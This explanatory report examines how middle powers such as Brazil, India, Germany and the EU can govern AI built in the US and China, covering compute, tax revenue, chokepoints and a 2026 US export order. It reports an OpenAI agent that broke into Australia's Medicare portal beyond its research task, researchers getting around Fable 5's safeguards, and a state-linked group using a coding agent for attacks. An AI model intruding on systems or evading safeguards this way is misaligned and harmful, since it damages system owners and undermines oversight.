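# Middle powers and AI governance: what Brazil, India, Germany and the EU can do about AI built elsewhere

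## Which states are middle powers, and what is strategic autonomy in AI?

A middle power is a state that ranks below the great powers but can still influence events beyond its borders. Writing about artificial intelligence uses the term more narrowly, for sizeable countries, such as Brazil and Germany, that buy and regulate the most capable AI models but do not build them. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of those models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, similarly distinguish "producer states" from "dependent states", and put the two producers' share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about ninety per cent.

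### How a frontier model is made and used

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training. The model predicts missing pieces of an enormous body of text, images and code, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse some requests. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them are frontier developers. Training requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

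Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The strongest models run in data centres that the developer or a cloud company controls. A hospital in São Paulo or a ministry in Berlin sends requests and receives answers through an app or a programming interface, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. Whoever runs the service can therefore change the model overnight or close the account.

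Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot take them back. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single AI chip, so a country that wants to run such a model for its hospitals and ministries still needs data centres.

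### A disputed term

In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) traces the idea of a middle power to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero, who meant a state strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label in the 1940s to claim a role in the new United Nations. Patrick finds that the term still has no agreed definition, threshold or list of members.

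Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, sort definitions of the term into four types. Functional definitions look at what a state contributes to international bodies. Hierarchical definitions rank states by economic or military size. Behavioural definitions include states that act like middle powers by building coalitions and working through institutions, and identity definitions include any state whose government claims the title. The difficulty of defining the term is clearest in the rankings. Canada and Australia, the classic examples, usually rank between eighth and fifteenth among some 195 states, well above the middle, while scholars have almost never counted Russia, Brazil or Iran as middle powers, although their economies are of broadly similar rank.

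Robertson and Carr argue that scholars kept three assumptions from the 1940s whatever definition they used: that middle powers look outward, prefer multilateral methods and behave as good international citizens. They compared these assumptions with two decades of conduct by six self-described middle powers (Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico) and found that the theory no longer helped to distinguish or interpret these states. They recommended that scholars stop using the concept. Higgott (2026), who helped write the behavioural definition in 1993, now concedes that the good-citizen model was always overstated. But he sees a newer, less deferential kind of middle power emerging, much of it in the global South, that deals with Washington and Beijing issue by issue.

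Writers on AI have mostly avoided this dispute. Chatham House, the London think tank, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. The definition in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of national rules, is the most precise. It counts as an AI middle power any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model's creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Hosting matters because training fixes a model's capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them.

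Schwab and colleagues credit the analyst Anton Leicht with an earlier definition of "middle powers" that covered only the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. They widened it because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and because Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

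This definition does not require states to behave well, so Robertson and Carr's main objection does not apply to it. But its members may share little except their dependence. Schwab and colleagues' composite score of economic, military, diplomatic and technical weight ranges from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France within their sample.

### Which states qualify

Schwab and colleagues determine which jurisdictions host a frontier developer by using the threshold in a 2025 California law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about four months. A jurisdiction counts as a middle power if, according to outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there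 had trained a model at or above the threshold.

Brazil, India and Germany all qualify as middle powers on this test, but Patrick notes that India sees itself as a future great power and that Brazil prefers to call itself a "major" or "emerging" power. In AI, the label describes a country's position in the supply of models, so it applies whether or not the government accepts it.

France and Canada are harder to classify. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below the line. A fixed line will become outdated as chips improve, however. Mistral could pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations while the leaders moved to ten times that amount, and France would then no longer count as a middle power even though it was as dependent as before. A more useful test seems to be whether a domestic model could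 replace the foreign frontier models in demanding work. For now, both tests classify France and Canada as middle powers.

The United Kingdom is the hardest state to classify. Schwab and colleagues count it as a middle power, even though Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. DeepMind's American owner, Alphabet, controls the budget and the chips, decides whether to release a model, and is subject to American export law. But many of the people who build Gemini work under British jurisdiction, which gives the British government influence over frontier development that no other middle power has, at least until the company moves them. It makes most sense to count the UK as a middle power with an unusual asset.

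The European Union counts as an actor of its own, although it is not a state, because its members have pooled several of the powers that matter most to AI companies: the rules of the single market, competition policy and external trade. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which introduced "general-purpose AI" as a legal category, applies in every member state. The EU is also a full member of the G20, the group of large economies.

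EU member governments decide for themselves on defence and national security, and the AI Act exempts systems that companies sell exclusively for those purposes. So the EU can set conditions for a chatbot on sale in Germany, but the German government chooses which model its army uses. Hugo Meijer, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, told a European Parliament hearing that strategic autonomy faced the most challenges in security and defence policy, Agence Europe reported.

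### Autonomy, self-sufficiency and sovereignty

Strategic autonomy is the ability to make and carry out one's own decisions without another state being able to veto them. In Europe the phrase originally referred to military independence. According to IRIS (2021), a French research institute, its first EU form, around the Cologne summit of 1999, was limited to the ability to send an expeditionary force to manage a crisis. A European Commission paper of 2013 broadened it to military independence in general.

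In November 2016, EU ministers agreed to act alone when necessary and with partners wherever possible. After 2016, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023*, the debate over strategic autonomy shifted to defending European interests amid Brexit, Donald Trump's first presidency and a more assertive China. The term now also covers economic policy and democratic values.

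The phrase has a different origin in India. Saran (2026), in *India's Strategic Autonomy*, traces it to around the time of the civil nuclear agreement that India and the United States announced in July 2005, when Delhi was drawing closer to Washington. Saran, a former foreign secretary, later joined the group that produced *Nonalignment 2.0*, a 2012 report. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, credits that report with the decisive reinterpretation, in which strategic autonomy is the permanent value of Indian foreign policy and non-alignment, the refusal to join either Cold War bloc, was only the means that served it at the time.

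Neither tradition requires a country to make everything itself. Higgott observes that India works with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean while buying Russian oil. Having several alternatives protects autonomy in such cases. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, applied this to AI in June 2026, after Washington put two of Anthropic's AI models under export controls. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as reported in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

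Chatham House judges self-sufficiency in AI impossible even for the United States and China, because the supply chains are too entangled. AI sovereignty is a looser aim, and governments invoke it for very different projects. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. The paper divides the supply of AI into eight layers: data, software and models, computing capacity, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and safety frameworks.

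A claim to sovereignty over AI means little unless it is clear which layer of AI it covers. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states could control inference, deployment, data and governance, but only a handful could train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

A country can have sovereignty over one layer of AI without having autonomy. It could keep all its citizens' records in domestic data centres and still rely on a single American company for the model that reads them. A country that owns very little could have more autonomy if it buys from rival suppliers in several countries, because none of them could cut off its access alone.

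### Dependence as a weapon

Most trade makes the two sides depend on each other. The dependence is asymmetrical when one side would suffer much more, or much sooner, if the trade stopped. A frontier developer that lost its customers in a mid-sized country would lose a fraction of its revenue, while banks and software firms there might lose a tool they need to operate. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who founded the study of interdependence in international relations, mainly analysed such two-sided relationships. They expected globalisation to produce many centres and asymmetrical dependence to shrink over time.

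Farrell and Newman (2019) argue the reverse in *Weaponised interdependence*. Networks of finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, since each newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state can use a hub for its own purposes if it has legal or physical authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The state can read the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. More broadly, a chokepoint is any supply that one or a few suppliers control and that others need and cannot soon replace.

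Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. It carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, which were easier to obtain because the cooperative kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. In March 2012 the EU, which was under American pressure and also worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks, and Iran lost much of its access to international payments.

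In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and threatened to reimpose the restrictions. The EU resisted, but SWIFT still disconnected key Iranian institutions. Farrell and Newman count the EU among the few actors with this kind of power, and SWIFT is based in the EU, yet the EU could not keep those institutions connected.

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes access to frontier models as a chokepoint that the US government can open or close as it sees fit. The surveillance effect plausibly applies to AI too, since requests from around the world pass through a few companies' data centres.

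The analogy is weaker in that a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a company can switch AI models without waiting for anyone else to switch. Farrell and Newman's theory excludes ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Frontier AI lies somewhere between a payment network and a commodity, and the strength of the chokepoint depends on how good the next-best model is and who controls it.

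Farrell and Newman's second condition, domestic institutions, also limits the threat. In their account of the internet, the United States could watch the traffic, but its laws and commitment to openness left it few ways to cut anyone off, though such laws and commitments can change.

### Carney's speech at Davos

Carney brought the case for joint action to a wide public on 20 January 2026, in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. President Trump was then openly threatening Denmark, a NATO ally, over Greenland. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) described "a rupture, not a transition", in which great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries. He called the wish for strategic autonomy understandable but warned that a world of national fortresses would be poorer and more fragile.

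Carney proposed that countries share the cost of resilience, because investing together is cheaper than each building its own defences. He argued that countries that negotiate one by one with a dominant power do so from weakness, and end up competing to be the most accommodating. He called for "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems. He mentioned AI in one sentence, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

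*The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), published by the Berlin think tank GPPi, rated Carney's speech the best account so far by a Western head of government of how middle powers could respond to the current situation, but asked for more realism. Higgott points out that many governments in the Global South had long held much the same position.

GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* records an objection from Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy. He argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment and that a collective strategy rests on a misunderstanding of international relations. Variable geometry partly answers him, because a coalition on one issue needs only a shared interest in that issue. But Carney addressed his sentence on AI to like-minded democracies, and he did not say what they would build, buy or refuse together.

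## Why can no middle power manage alone?

Carney's proposal makes sense only if countries cannot get what they need from AI by acting separately. They need some influence over how developers build frontier models, protection for workers' incomes and tax revenue, and protection from accidents and misuse. The evidence that a middle power cannot manage alone is strongest for influence and most contested for the economy.

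### Influence over how models are built

A frontier developer's staff decide what data a model learns from, which abilities to strengthen, which dangers to test for and when to release it. A government can affect those decisions if the company operates under its laws or needs something the country supplies. Compute and capital are the largest inputs, and apart from some parts of the chip supply chain, middle powers contribute little to either.

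The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Woodward and Rogoyski's ninety per cent figure for the American and Chinese share of compute comes from this estimate. They took it from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, first published in April 2026.

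The ninety per cent figure is a single estimate, more than a year old and based on thin data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says its dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, but considers the overall distribution broadly representative. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China publishes so little about its computing infrastructure.

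In October 2026 Epoch AI released an estimate based on a different method, which tracks the chips themselves through customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this estimate, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for everyone else, nearly twice the older figure. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at about a third of the country's compute. By either method, all countries other than the United States and China together have less than a fifth of the total.

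Companies rent out computing power over the internet, so a chip's location does not determine who uses it. A Brazilian firm can rent a cluster in Virginia, and an American cloud company can run one in Abu Dhabi. Ownership is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

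The gap in money is wider. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which cautions that the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. Brookings puts total capital spending by five of them above $700 billion, though not all of that is for AI. The EU hopes to raise €30 billion of public and private money for up to seven very large data centres, which is about 5 per cent of that one-year sum. CNAS finds that outside the ten largest spenders, the sums governments have disclosed for national AI projects rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars per country,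 and its totals include plans that are not yet funded.

Spending does not turn directly into capability. The best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk's report on the AI Index. But China has more compute than any middle power, so its result may not carry over to a country with a modest budget. Money alone may not be enough either. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, observes that Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources.

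Costs also keep rising. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski's range of 2 to 3.5 comes from a 2024 paper, so it may not describe the past two years well. Newer hardware data show a similar pace, with Epoch AI finding in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A country would have to increase its purchases by that factor every year just to keep its share.

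Suppose a government budgets for a model equal to today's best and needs three years to build the data centre and train the model. If the cost of matching the frontier grows 2.4 times a year, by then it would be about fourteen times the government's budget. If the trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continues, the hardware for the leading cluster will cost $200 billion by 2030.

South Korea is a good test of what a determined middle power can do, since it has a large electronics industry and a government programme to train models from scratch. One result is A.X K1, built by a consortium led by SK Telecom. CNAS lists it as having 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at any one time. The consortium trained it on about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), using up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. A common rule of thumb is six operations per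 active parameter per token, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fiftieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for a frontier model. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 59 from the United States. That is impressive for a country of about 52 million people, but it does not give South Korea a say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its next model.

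Most national projects also depend on the companies they are meant to offset. Of the 185 projects in the CNAS index, 59 per cent concern infrastructure such as data centres. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of these. More than three-fifths of all infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure" to another layer of American technology. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, but such projects can still run on imported chips.

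Middle powers do better on talent. The Next Web (2026), citing the AI Index, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and that Switzerland now has the most AI researchers and developers per head. These figures don't show where most of the world's AI researchers work, because a count per head favours small, rich countries and a drop in new arrivals leaves out the people who moved earlier. Researchers also need chips. A researcher in Zurich who wants to test an idea at frontier scale has to work for, or with, a company that owns a very large cluster, and that company is probably American.

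### Income and tax revenue

AI could make a country richer and still leave its government with less money. Suppose a German insurer spends €10 million a year on employing claims handlers, of which 40 per cent, or €4 million, goes to taxes and social contributions. The insurer then replaces them all with an AI service from an American developer for €2 million a year. It saves €8 million a year, and the other €2 million goes abroad. If the insurer keeps the savings as profit and pays 30 per cent tax on them, the government gets €2.4 million a year instead of €4 million.

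The effect on Germany depends on whether the claims handlers find new work. If they all find jobs at the same pay, the country is better off by €8 million a year. If none of them does, national income falls by the €2 million that the insurer now pays abroad, and the government loses €1.6 million in tax while also having to pay unemployment benefits. The country gains once the handlers earn more than a fifth of their old pay in new jobs, but tax revenue recovers only once they earn more than two-fifths.

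The price of the AI service matters as much as the new jobs. If the service cost €8 million a year instead of €2 million, the handlers would need to earn 80 per cent of their old pay for the country to break even, and 85 per cent for tax revenue to do so. The figures are invented, but the result is fairly general. A state that taxes wages more heavily than profits can lose revenue even while national income rises. If the insurer passed its savings on through lower premiums, policyholders would benefit, but the government would probably collect even less.

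Domestic companies can lose business in the same way. The customers of a translation agency in Munich may start paying a foreign developer directly. They save money, but the agency's profits disappear, along with the tax on them.

A state that hosts a frontier developer can recover some of this. It can tax the developer's profits, its engineers' salaries and its shareholders' gains, and spend the money on benefits or retraining. A middle power can tax much less of this income. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, and an American developer can serve German customers from a data centre in Texas. Value-added tax covers imported services, but business customers can usually reclaim it. Brazil, which has no income tax treaty with the United States, taxes many payments for imported services at source,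 though the buyer often bears the cost.

A government can also tax a developer's local revenue, as several European countries do with large online platforms. The developer may then raise its prices, and the US government may retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

For now there is little profit for any country to tax. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of about $559 million, or about 5 per cent of revenue, with losses likely to return later in the year. The worry about lost income mostly concerns a future in which AI from a few developers does a large share of the world's office work and those developers can charge high prices for it.

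Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt this future will arrive. They expect most of the value from AI to go to the companies and people who use it, because customers can switch models by editing a setting. Developers therefore have to compete on price, and open-weight models limit how much they can charge. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Such competition would keep the insurer's foreign bill closer to €2 million than to €8 million.

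They think large profits will go to the makers of scarce hardware. AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of one advanced production line at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2025. They cite a projection that this share will reach 60 per cent in 2026. Some middle powers benefit from this boom. South Korea has the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung, the Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Germany has Zeiss, which supplies the optics for them. Brazil has no comparable company, so it would have less to offset a loss of income elsewhere.

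Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that a lack of intelligence rarely holds an organisation back. A tax authority could use a model to flag suspected fraud, but it must still justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps little with that. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 onwards on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. On this view, the gains from AI go to whoever reorganises work well, and a country can do that without its own frontier developer.

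This is a convincing answer to the fear that income will drain abroad, if several developers stay close to the frontier and cheap alternatives stay good. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept, however, that developers might pull ahead in some fields, such as coding, where heavy use of a model could help improve it. They want middle powers to fund a shared open model as insurance, in case one supplier locks in the market or a government rations access, as the US government briefly did in June 2026.

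Competition between developers helps the claims handlers less, because it lowers the insurer's bill abroad but does not create new jobs for them. Still, if most of the gains stay with German companies and customers, the German government can tax and redistribute those gains under its own laws. A country that adopts AI well and shifts some of its taxes from wages to profits and consumption could probably protect much of its revenue on its own, although companies might respond by moving profits elsewhere. The economic argument for joint action therefore seems weaker than the argument about influence, and it rests mainly on the fact that no single middle power can keep the market for models competitive.

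### Harm that crosses borders

AI systems can cause damage in any country with an internet connection, but developers hold most of the information needed to detect and prevent it. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign and, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, estimated that the agent had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A developer can look for signs of such attacks across its customers' activity, while each victim sees only its own network.

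Access for testing is similarly restricted. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested how well the open-weight model Kimi K3 could hack. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

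The testers ran the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so a government with access only to the public versions could easily underestimate the models. The UK's role in these tests suggests that a middle power can get this kind of access if it has enough expertise to offer, though few other middle powers have an institute of similar standing.

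### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026, Australia learned how little a government may know about an AI incident on its own systems. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has an online portal for Medicare statistics. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the portal. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

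OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending but had not given it a public model's usual safeguards. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Then, without an account or password, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or other personal information.

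OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company first told someone in Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, about 92 days after the break-in. For the first 83 of those days, OpenAI had told nobody in the Australian government.

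Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). The government also ordered a review by its own agencies. On 10 November it announced that it would set up a dedicated AI safety regulator and require companies to report breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). This went further than the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which had recommended only that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

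The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider new criminal penalties, possibly including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to do the testing. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

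Australia could have prevented some of this without anyone's help. The agent exploited a flaw in a public website, and Services Australia might have found the flaw or noticed the intrusion itself. Albanese called the direct effects minor. The review recommends measures that any government can take alone, such as replacing old systems and connecting fewer of them to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski also stress that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

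Domestic law can do less about the developer. The agent was not on sale in Australia, so rules for models on the Australian market might not have covered it. A duty to report helps only once the developer notices the problem, which may have taken OpenAI almost eight weeks. PM&C's reviewers acknowledge that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do and how they behave. They also advise the government to keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, because this would give the government more leverage over them. Other middle powers have the same reason to attract the same few companies, and a developer that can choose between countries can favour the one that asks the least of it.

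## How can a foreign government cut off access to AI?

A frontier developer must obey the government of the country where it is headquartered. Most customers abroad use its models on servers the developer controls, so that government can cut them off by giving an order to one company. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026. Axios reported that, according to the research firm Gartner, no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

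### The shutdown of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June the company extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Anthropic had also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but an ENISA source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said nobody had confirmed the arrangement yet.

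On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report.

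On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

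The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

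Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. He dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that every organisation on the list was American.

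That same day OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the US government's request, released them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Within a fortnight, the US government had restricted one leading developer by order and another by request.

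On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to report malicious activity to the US government. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, but announced no comparable promise to any other government.

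Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing it by 10 September, about three months after the original offer, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release that month, so not every American model was delayed as long.

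### Is remote use an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology. The department can publish a general rule or send a company an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that particular transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

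Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Nobody had used these powers against every foreign person regardless of country before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

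It is also doubtful that using a model from abroad counts as receiving an export. When an engineer in Munich asks Fable 5 to check some code, the engineer receives only text, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked this power.

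The department could argue that access to a model eventually gives the technology away. A foreign developer can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, rejects this argument by analogy to software. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Likewise, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model an export.

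Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build or use a controlled cyber tool. A ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution against such answers, but it would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was the factual point in dispute.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to annul it. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The Commerce Department can therefore try the same method again with no ruling against it. Congress may also grant clearer authority. In July a Democrat and a Republican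 in the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

The US government had earlier tried to ration AI by country through a published rule. In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips. It put countries into three tiers:

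| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies, including Germany, France, Japan and the UK | Few limits on chip purchases |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Brazil, India and Poland | A cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, with ways to obtain more |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | In effect, a ban |

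The tiers split the EU's single market, with ten member states in the first tier and seventeen in the second. A cloud company could have built a very large data centre much more easily in Germany than in neighbouring Poland. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but did not stop foreigners from using those models over the internet.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

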